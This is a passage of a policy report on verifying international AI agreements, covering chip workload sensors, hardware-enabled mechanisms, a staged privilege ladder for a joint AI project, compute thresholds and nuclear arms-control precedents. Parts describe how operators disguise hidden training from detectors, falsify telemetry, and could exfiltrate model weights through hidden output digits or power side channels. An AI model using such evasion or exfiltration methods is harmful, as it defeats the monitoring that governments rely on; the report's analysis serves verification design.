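Sensors have done better at recognising what kind of work a chip is doing. Training and inference (running a finished model) use power in different patterns, partly because a chip used for training periodically stops to update the model.

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari showed in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that nine readings already available on Nvidia chips could reveal these patterns. They sampled measures such as temperature, memory use and power once a second, without noticeably slowing the chip. Their classifier averaged about 98% accuracy across 20 families of disguise, but caught the hardest disguise only 43% of the time. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a determined operator could falsify them.

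In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

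They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its training data. It detected three of the four at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote that rule with the fourth disguise in mind, so this result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect a new one.

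*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tests a different approach that needs no examples of cheating. The method records an H200 chip's supply current during permitted work and flags anything that looks different. The recordings covered 23.4 hours, including training under five kinds of disguise. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds.

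The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. If every chip in a 10,000-chip cluster had its own monitor and the same rate held, inspectors would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger many at once, but nobody has tested this on a cluster.

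An alarm means only that the work does not match the declaration. The method depends heavily on the reference recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which inspectors would notice at once. A different fault was much worse because the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. A small amount of prohibited work in the reference could also cause the monitor to miss such work.

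Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the reference recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run a known training job on the chip to check that the alarm still works. This requires physical access, so the sensors would not entirely replace visits.

The two current-probe studies provide little evidence so far about frontier training. Both used an H200 hosted by Amodo, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. The disguises also did not adapt to the detector, though a government's engineers would try to make theirs do so. For whole data centres, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, reports a method that detects training hidden in declared inference, but all of its power data are simulated.

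### Re-running declared work

Sensors are most useful when inspectors know that the declared work happened. They can check a training run by repeating parts of it. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between copies. Inspectors choose an interval at random, start from the earlier copy, repeat the training and compare the result with the later copy.

Repeating part of a training run need not take much computing. For a 10^25 FLOP run, 1,000 H100s could repeat 1% in about three days. The harder problem is that training rarely gives exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. Some false records could therefore pass, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for catching them among the field's unsolved problems.

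The work would take place in a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides guard. Inspectors would supply and secure the computers, while the operator would control what information left the building. The two sides would have to agree on which chips to use. The operator's type of chip gives the closest comparison but might contain a backdoor. Software could imitate the chip, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real one. Alternatively, the operator could convert its code to run on chips that the inspectors trust.

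### Functions built into the hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms could record a chip's work directly, so inspectors would not have to infer it from power use or network traffic. The three main proposals differ in what they record and in whom the parties must trust.

| Mechanism | Inputs | Outputs | What the parties must trust | Fits existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential Computing | Encrypted models, data and test programs | A result, signed to show which program produced it | The chip's designer and manufacturer, its secret key, and its resistance to physical attack | Only chips that already have the feature, such as the H100 |
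| On-chip operation counters | The operations that the chip performs | A signed total, or a halt when an allowance runs out | The same, and that nobody can reset or bypass the counter | Ordinary counters exist, but secure ones need new chips |
| FlexHEG | Instructions and data passing to and from the chip, and the agreed rules | Permission or refusal to run, and signed statements about the work | The secure processor, its sealed enclosure, and whoever can change the rules | Perhaps in some versions, but the strongest need redesigned hardware around the chip |

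Confidential Computing is the most developed approach, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that current versions did not support work spread over several AI chips, such as frontier training. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would.

The security record is also discouraging. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers in 2024 found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's Confidential Computing and related features. Engineers can fix some flaws with a software update, but others are permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

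Operation counters would provide the total needed for compute accounting. The H100 already counts operations, but Nvidia designed its counters to find faults, not to withstand tampering by the chip's owner. James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security circuits across a chip, each of which would disable part of it when an authorised allowance ran out. With 10,000 circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, the system would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Counters don't record what the operations were for, so inspectors would still need another way to distinguish training from inference.

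FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is more ambitious because it could prevent violations as well as report them. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the example of a chip that will not continue a training run until the model has passed required safety tests. A secure processor would check compliance locally, so it would not have to send details of the work to a foreign regulator. An agreed group of governments could update the rules, and the chip would disable itself if someone tried to open its enclosure.

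Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse believe this is technically feasible, but Ammann helped propose the design. According to Ansari, by April 2026 nobody had manufactured it, tested it against physical attack, or published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. Even if the enclosure works well, a government may be reluctant to depend on chips that other governments can stop.

Breaking into chips one at a time would be expensive even for a state. Ansari considers a backdoor planted during design or manufacture the more serious danger, because it could affect an entire production run. Off-chip devices avoid some of this risk, since inspectors can choose a separate supplier for them. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such devices could cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

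### Ansari's ratings

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale based on technology readiness levels. Some appear more than once because different versions are at different stages.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now (TRL 7–9) | Cloud providers' records; workload classification with cooperative operators; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspections; cloud access controls; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
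| Near term (TRL 4–6) | Workload classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; software location checks; chip registries; commercial remote attestation (a chip proving its state to a distant computer); external limits on networking; supply-chain controls |
| Needs research and development (TRL 2–3) | On-chip operation counters; Confidential Computing for workload verification; proof of training; FlexHEG; remote attestation that resists states; off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
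| Speculative (TRL 1) | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties; networking limits built into chips; remote disablement, for political reasons |

Of the six mechanisms that Ansari names as the core of treaty verification, four (operation counters, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches) need research and development. The other two are further along: inspectors can already visit data centres, and governments already restrict chip-making equipment. So the main finding, that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature, is true of the tools that would show what chips are doing but not of all six mechanisms.

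A high rating also does not mean a method works well. Export controls are in the top group, even though smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature. The researcher did not survey engineers, and classified work could be further ahead.

Experiments since April support some ratings and complicate others. Workload classification still looks near-term. Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested it against evasion. Three studies have now done so, with mostly good results on small workloads, which corresponds to roughly level 4.

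Power monitoring now looks better for detecting training. When Ansari wrote, no published study had measured how often it would mistake other work for training, and Kimpson has since reported false-alarm rates for a current probe. But it looks worse for estimating the amount of computing, since the A100 measurements suggest that a meter alone is a poor guide. "Deployable now" should therefore apply only to coarse uses, such as noticing that a large cluster is running.

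Proof of training still belongs in the research group. The gateway, which is still only a design, would give inspectors reliable records to check. Cryptographic alternatives have also had setbacks. Kimpson and colleagues cite 2026 work in which researchers found a way to pass one kind of proof that a model had run as claimed, using little computation.

The low ratings for on-chip methods are also justified. Kimpson and colleagues write in the November version of their paper that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's internal measurements do not yet exist. A 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gave enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. This weakens the case for Confidential Computing, secure counters and FlexHEG, which all need a processor that both sides trust. Software location checks are the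 clearest case of a rating that may be too cautious, at least when chip owners cooperate, because Nvidia's tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

### What a verified test proves

Even perfect workload verification could show only that a model passed a certain safety test, not that the test was good. Baker and colleagues warn that rules based on a benchmark score or an amount of computing may not capture what governments want to prevent. They suggest setting cautious thresholds where nobody can define the danger precisely, and reviewing them regularly as understanding improves.

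A safety test result can also go out of date without further training. Ansari notes that giving a trained model more computing time for each answer can substantially change how risky it is. A model might pass a test when given a minute per question but fail when given a day. Inspectors would need to know how the member meant to use the model, and then verify that the member used it that way.

Confidentiality makes good testing harder. A fixed test works well on a sealed computer that releases only a verdict. Human experts often learn more by adjusting their approach after each answer, but they could also learn secrets about the model. A developer that sees the questions in advance can prepare the model for them, while one that does not has to trust that the questions will not extract more information than they should.

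A readiness condition for a model's safety should therefore name both the evaluation and the hardware that runs it, and set a pass mark for each. Red teams could give the evaluators models with known dangerous abilities and count how many the evaluators miss.

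## Which privileges each capability could unlock

The more harm that would remain after the project withdrew a privilege, the better the verification tool has to be. The table below applies this test to six privileges, starting with the one founders could grant most easily.

| Privilege | Claim to verify | Tools | What withdrawal recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the project's own computers | The user is who it says it is and runs only permitted jobs | Customer checks and the project's own records, both available now | All future use, but not results already delivered |
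| Chips on the member's soil | The chips are where the member declared them and do only permitted work | Inspections now, location software in early use, workload sensors in laboratory tests | Future supplies and spare parts, but the chips themselves only if the member returns them or the project can lock them |
| Safety research | The member uses it for safety and passes on nothing dangerous | None that can follow knowledge | Future results only |
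| Capability research | The member does not use it for forbidden training or pass it on | None that can follow knowledge, though chip checks can limit large-scale use | Future results only |
| Use of weights in a sealed environment | The weights cannot leave and do only approved work | Commercial versions that a state could probably break | Almost everything if the seal held, nothing if it failed |
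| A full copy of the weights | Nobody copies, alters or misuses the model | None | Nothing |

Better verification technology would help with some of these privileges far more than others. Harack and colleagues rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement today, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They judged that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after those five years. They gave agreements to share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks the same rating at both dates, which was that states could verify them if the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. That rating seems right for knowledge but too pessimistic for chips, because a sender that could verify what a data centre computed would also know how the chips it had supplied were being used.

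### Time on the project's own machines

Hosted access means a member sends work over a network to computers the project runs. The member might query one of the project's models, or rent machines and run its own code. In either case, the project needs no location checks or foreign inspectors, because it can read its own usage records, refuse jobs and close accounts.

A compute provider needs to know who its customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warns that if the United States alone imposed such checks, it could drive privacy-minded customers to countries with lighter rules. It suggests an intergovernmental body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Members of a joint project could use such a body to share the names of customers they had turned away, so that a company refused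 in one member state could not simply apply in another.

Withdrawing access is quick, but a member keeps every answer it has received and could train a cheaper model on a large collection of them, a practice called distillation. The project can cap the number of queries, but a cap low enough to prevent distillation might be too low for a national health service.

For several years, researchers have discussed hosted access as a way to share the benefits of AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to groups that private developers serve poorly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a hypothetical "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and notes that many international agreements include benefit-sharing as part of a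 deal. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries in effect receive payment for genetic resources.

Members of a joint project would give up their own frontier training in exchange for privileges. Hosted access is the privilege the project could grant soonest, because it would not require new verification technology. The project could also withdraw access if a member broke the deal.

### Chips on a member's soil

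A member may want its own chips for speed, for privacy, or so that a foreign host cannot cut it off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led partnership that would first use the newest chips to train a frontier model, then sell or transfer those chips to licensed organisations in participating states. This would keep members slightly behind the project, and a member that left would be stuck with ageing hardware.

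If a member expelled the inspectors, the project could not retrieve the chips it had already sent. It would then matter how long the member needed to do something dangerous with them. The table shows how long H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take to do 10^26 FLOP.

| Chips held by the member | Time to do 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 19 months |
| 20,000 | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

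A project can therefore make up for weak verification tools by sending a member fewer chips. Even a slow vote on sanctions would come in time if the country had 5,000 chips, but with 100,000 the member might finish what the sanctions were meant to stop before the other governments agreed on what had happened.

Workload verification would allow larger numbers of chips, since the project would not have to assume the worst about each one. It might also benefit exporters. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States restricts exports of high-end chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If inspectors could check how buyers used the chips, American companies could sell more of them without giving up the security goals of the restrictions.

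### Research

No instrument can track how ideas spread. A workload monitor might show that a member had trained a model, but not whose methods the member used or whether one of its scientists had explained them to a colleague abroad.

Verification matters less for safety research, because most of it would do little harm if misused and everyone benefits when members have safer models. The project could share it from the start, but deciding what counts as safety research is difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to draw the line for a different purpose, to limit how much computing AI companies use to improve their models. They consider the boundary too fuzzy to classify all work correctly. They would rather label harmless work as capability research than let dangerous work through, and they treat work that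 uses very little computing as negligible.

A joint project could adopt their caution, but it could not ignore small experiments as they do. An afternoon's work on eight chips uses little of a company's computing budget, but the idea behind it may be very valuable to a rival.

One compromise is to share findings without the methods or evidence behind them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did something similar when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Members of a joint project might accept conclusions on these terms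 from an evaluator they trusted, but their own scientists would learn much less than if they saw the methods and evidence.

Capability research is the hardest kind to share safely, because the project cannot take it back and the harm could be large. The main reassurance is that some methods are of little use without many chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A member with a small cluster would gain almost nothing from full access to this technique.

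Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a 2025 paper whose thesis is that a handful of such methods account for the vast majority of apparent progress in the efficiency of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. If that is right, a project could share these methods with members whose chips it could count, and withhold methods that work just as well on a few hundred chips. It would have to test each method at several scales to know which kind it was. The protection would end if a member later bought or smuggled in a large cluster, because the member would still have the research.

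### Sealed weights and full copies

The 2025 proposal for an American-led partnership gives members two ways to use a finished model. Users could send queries to the project, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in a member state to serve local users. Running the model in several countries could be faster and more efficient, but a transfer gives the recipient a chance to copy the weights.

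A sealed environment is meant to allow local use without that chance. The model would run on machines in the member's territory, inside an enclosure that users could send questions to but not open. Harack and colleagues describe several ways to build the boundary. The operator could cut all remote connections, special hardware could record everything that crossed the boundary, or gateways could encrypt all outgoing data with two keys, one held by each side, so that neither could read a copy without the other's consent. A project could use both recording and encryption.

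None of these is ready to protect frontier weights from the government of the country that hosts them. Harack and colleagues believe existing hardware could come close to what they want, but know of no system that has achieved it. They also write that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that reaching this standard would take years. An operator might leak data by hiding it in the last digits of a model's numerical outputs, and someone measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second could extract information even with Confidential Computing switched on.

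A project can slow the theft of a model by limiting how fast data can leave the enclosure. Suppose the limit is 1 megabit per second, enough text for about 1,000 people to use the model at once. A one-terabyte model is 8 million megabits, so stealing it would take 93 days even if the thief used the whole connection. If the thief could hide stolen data in only 1% of the traffic, it would take 25 years. But serving a million people at once would require a connection 1,000 times as fast, and a thief using 1% of that traffic would finish in nine days. Sealed use is therefore much safer for a research institute than for a country's public services.

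Limits on traffic do not stop someone from opening the machine and reading its memory directly. To prevent that, the enclosure has to destroy its keys before the intruder reaches them, since finding out a day later is little help. If the enclosure can do this, the project can end the privilege by refusing to renew the keys, which leaves the member with an encrypted file it cannot use.

A full copy has no such protection, and no tool now in development would provide it. Detection could at best show the founders that sharing the copy had been a mistake. Forethought treats the release of weights as a major decision, which requires the support of two-thirds of the founding members and two-thirds of the vote. Its draft treaty also defines a secure model as one that states cannot steal and that nobody can realistically alter into an unsafe one. A member with a full copy could retrain the model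 cheaply, so most releases would not meet this definition.

A project could justify giving a member a full copy of a model if the model adds little to what anyone can already download. The harm from misuse is then small, and it hardly matters that the project cannot get the copy back. On this basis, a project could hand over old models without waiting for any verification technology.

### One applicant, four steps

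The ladder below illustrates how these privileges might fit together. It is based on the evidence about each tool, but nobody has proposed it as a policy. The applicant is an invented medium-sized country that has no frontier laboratory, wants AI for its hospitals and universities, and will admit inspectors. The founders partly trust it but plan for the possibility that its government will cheat.

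| Step | What has to be ready | What the applicant gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declarations, inspections and customer checks, all available in 2026 | Queries to the project's models, metered machine time, most safety research, and 5,000 chips at one site with resident inspectors |
| 2 | Location verification that a government could not easily fool | Permission to spread the 5,000 chips over ten sites, with surprise visits instead of resident inspectors |
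| 3 | Workload verification that has survived red teaming on whole clusters | 20,000 chips in one connected cluster, and selected capability research |
| 4 | Hardware-enabled mechanisms that have survived physical attack by a state's engineers | Sealed use of frontier weights on its own soil, and more chips, which the project could lock remotely |

The applicant benefits substantially at step one. Its hospitals can use the project's best models immediately, and its universities can train small models on the project's machines, where the project meters their computing use. Inspectors keep the 5,000 chips in small, separate groups to hinder training. If the government expelled the inspectors, it would need 19 months to perform 10^26 FLOP, and it would lose its hosted access the same day.

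Location verification adds less than the attention it gets in Washington suggests. It shows where the chips are but not what they are doing, so it gives the founders no reason to allow more powerful uses. It does save labour. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at each of ten sites would take about 100 staff, whereas timing checks and occasional visits might need only a small team. With fewer inspectors needed per site, the applicant could put chips near the hospitals that use them. Scattering the chips would also make it harder to train a large model on them, though developers are getting better at training across distant sites.

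Workload verification makes a bigger difference because inspectors no longer have to keep the chips apart. The country could run a cluster, serve models to its whole population and train modest models of its own. At 40% of peak speed, 20,000 H100s can do about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so inspectors would have to account for 96% of the chips' computation to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has shown that sensors can do this for a cluster.

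Capability research fits awkwardly at step three because workload verification does not check whether the country keeps the research to itself, which is the claim that matters. Verification only makes it harder to use the research for a large, forbidden training run on chips the project knows about. The founders would also rely on the country's record during the earlier steps, which may be the best evidence they ever get.

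At step four, the new hardware makes two privileges easier to withdraw. The project could send more chips because it could lock them remotely. It could also put frontier weights in an enclosure inside the country and let the keys expire if something went wrong. Progress could stop at step three for a long time, since much of this hardware is still at the research stage.

None of the ladder's four steps gives the country a full copy of a frontier model. The ladder would work less well for China. China could take the hosted access in step one, but location checks would miss its many domestically made and smuggled chips.

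### Dependence on the host

Hosted access appeals to founders because they can end it within hours, and members may dislike it for the same reason. A country that built its hospital records and tax system around a model hosted in Virginia would have to worry that any dispute with Washington might end its access. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes a similar divide that already exists between a few rich countries, the "Compute North", which have priority access to AI chips and legal authority over them, and the "Compute South", which has to rent access.

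*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends protecting users of shared public computing through measures such as open standards, work that can move between facilities, contracts that protect users' data and weights, and independent review of who qualifies. These measures would help a university that wanted to move its code to another cluster, but they would help much less if the project had a monopoly on frontier models, as Forethought intends, because there would be nowhere else to take the work.

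The terms for withdrawing access could give members more protection. A project could stop a suspicious job immediately but give 90 days' notice before ending ordinary services such as medical queries. It could also require several members to agree before anyone was cut off, a safeguard Baker and colleagues recommend for verification tools that can also be used for enforcement. Under Forethought's treaty, the United States could end a member's access alone unless the treaty listed this as a major decision.

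Members could also keep an older, less capable model on their own machines as a backup, so that a hospital, for example, could keep working if hosted access stopped. Together these measures make hosted access a reasonable first privilege for a country with no frontier AI of its own. A country that could build its own would probably want something the host could not switch off, and that has to wait for better verification.

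### Better algorithms

Every chip-based check assumes that dangerous models need a lot of chips. Better algorithms weaken this assumption because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computing.

Two AI companies published new evidence on this in late 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of his company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He proposed that developers set common limits based partly on this measure, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with the same data for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

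The article is also relevant to anyone who hopes to govern AI by counting chips. The Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

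This is a serious problem for Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP. A country could train a model comparable to most of the 2026 Claude models with less than a tenth of its allowance and remain in good standing. Two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic has been asking for 10^25 since June.

If the project lowered its limit, verification would become harder. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, cutting the limit from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP would raise the share of a year's work that inspectors have to verify from 21% to more than 99%. A tool that was ready for the old limit might therefore be useless for the new one.

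In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news "really bad" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power. The post singles out Plan A, a proposal under which developers would have to publish their algorithmic advances. Publication was supposed to be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit the advances, but that argument fails if small clusters are enough.

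Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, was less alarmed. Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the largest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods have since become three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would then still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. These figures are guesses, but the reasoning suggests that a project should keep lowering its limit as algorithms improve and need not abandon limits.

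A developer can also need many chips even if its final training run is small. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money goes to serving customers, but Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards.

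Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship:

Rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

On this model, a country with as much research talent as a leading developer but a tenth of its computing power would progress 35% as fast. With a hundredth of the computing power, it would progress 13% as fast, so limits on chips would slow it considerably but not stop it.

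Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more doubtful about such limits. He catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing each took to develop. His analysis suggests that caps on computing alone would not dramatically slow innovation. But he also found that, among the innovations that used significant resources, the amount needed was doubling every year. If that continued, a fixed cap would constrain innovation more over time.

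If research depends on total computing, inspectors should measure the total, not just look for large runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their chip-hours by purpose and that auditors check the logs. They do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to show whether a country had a large research programme. It would not rule out a single hidden model, because 6% of a year's work by 100,000 H100s is about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, possibly more than some of the 2026 Claude models took.

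A project could also make its rules depend on what a model can do. Pretraining loss would be a poor measure of this because it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. A developer could also make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model and outside evaluators with access to unreleased models. In a joint project, chip-based checks would help those evaluators identify which models a member had trained.

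Step three of the ladder would need particular care because each piece of capability research the project shares could reduce the number of chips a member needs to train a dangerous model. If a shared method halved the computing required, a member with 20,000 chips could train such a model in half the time, and inspectors would have to catch hidden runs half as large. Before sharing a method, the project should therefore work out how far the method would lower the limit and confirm that its tools could still enforce the lower limit.

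## Earlier agreements that waited for verification

Governments have previously made access and agreements wait for verification. The five cases below range from atomic secrets to passports. They show how such waits go wrong, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often this happens.

| Case | On hold during the wait | What had to be ready | Who judged | Length of wait | What ended it |
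|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Atomic know-how and an end to American bomb-making | An international authority in control of uranium and dangerous plants | Never settled | No release | The plan failed, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Ratification and an exchange of test data | An accurate way to measure explosions | The US government and Senate | 16 years | A joint experiment and new inspection rules |
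| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Legal force and on-site inspections | A monitoring network, plus 44 ratifications | Each of the 44 states | 30 years so far | Nothing yet |
| Bulgaria and Romania in Schengen | Travel without border checks | Border equipment, databases and procedures | Experts, then every member government | 13 years after the experts approved | A political bargain |
| Visa-free travel to the United States | Nothing, though travellers stood to lose visa-free entry | Passports with biometric chips | Congress and the Department of Homeland Security | 2 years | The chips arrived |

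### Atomic secrets in stages

In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities as the authority took charge. Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the letter that accompanied the plan, described four points of disclosure:

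1. During negotiations, other governments would learn enough to understand the proposals.
2. Once the authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. When it was ready to run factories, it would receive the industrial know-how.
4. When it was ready to do research on explosives, it would learn how to build the bomb.

The plan from Acheson's committee left the most dangerous knowledge to be disclosed last, much as a joint AI project would leave model weights. The committee estimated that even the first disclosure might save a well-equipped rival up to a year on a five-year bomb programme.

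The condition was more about the readiness of an institution than of a device. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the consultants' chapter on the transition, makes control of raw materials the first job and suggests that the authority might have to certify its own success before moving on. It leaves most of the timetable to negotiators. It also notes that American plants and stockpiles would still be in the United States during the transition, so the country would be ahead if the plan collapsed.

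Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a stricter version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs only after a control system was working and penalties for violators were in place. No country could veto the penalties.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps because it would have to reveal its uranium deposits early on, while the United States went on making bombs almost to the end. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the plan allowed this. Henry Wallace, President Truman's commerce secretary, had the same complaint. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) quotes his remark that Washington was asking Moscow "to reveal her only two cards immediately" and would then decide whether to keep playing. The two cards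 were American ignorance of Soviet uranium and thorium, and of how far Soviet scientists had got.

The Soviet disclosures would have been as irreversible as the American ones. Once the United States knew where the mines and laboratories were, it could have bombed them. An applicant to a joint AI project would take a similar risk by declaring its data centres, since a hostile government could use the list to plan sabotage. The applicant would normally have to declare them before it received anything in return.

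The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order by putting disarmament before controls. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, so the United States would have had to disarm before it knew whether controls worked. An American plan of December 1945 had been more flexible, because it let a new stage begin before the previous one was complete. By the summer of 1946, neither side was willing to go first.

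They also disagreed about who should decide when each stage was complete. The commission's majority wanted the commission to decide, but most of its members sided with Washington. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation expected any controlling body to be American in practice. At the end of December 1946, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

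Better inspection technology would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, who led the Soviet side in the talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Soviet leaders might have been more accommodating if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. Historians disagree about how sincere Baruch was. Some of his changes to the earlier proposal may have been meant to protect private mining companies or limit American losses if the plan failed, but one historian considers the plan an obvious propaganda ploy.

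The Americans also misjudged how long they could wait. General Leslie Groves, who had run their bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. It tested one in August 1949, after which the secrets Washington was withholding were worth much less. One of the plan's technical safeguards was "denatured" nuclear fuel that supposedly could not be used in a bomb, but no such fuel is possible.

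Of the five cases, this one most resembles sharing frontier model weights between rivals. The main difference is that AI has spread much further. Private companies in several countries already build it, so an applicant that disliked the terms would start from a stronger position than the Soviet Union did.

### Measuring Soviet explosions

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they observed the limit from 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until 11 December 1990.

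The dispute was about how to measure an explosion from thousands of kilometres away. As van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain, seismologists measured the size of the shock waves and converted it into an explosive yield with this formula:

Seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B come from explosions of known size. The American values came largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakened them less, so an explosion there looked bigger than one of the same size in Nevada. American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, it gave 300 kilotons.

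In 1977, a US Air Force panel accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields were too high but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating them. Some tests near the limit therefore appeared to exceed it, and for most of the 1980s American administrations accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

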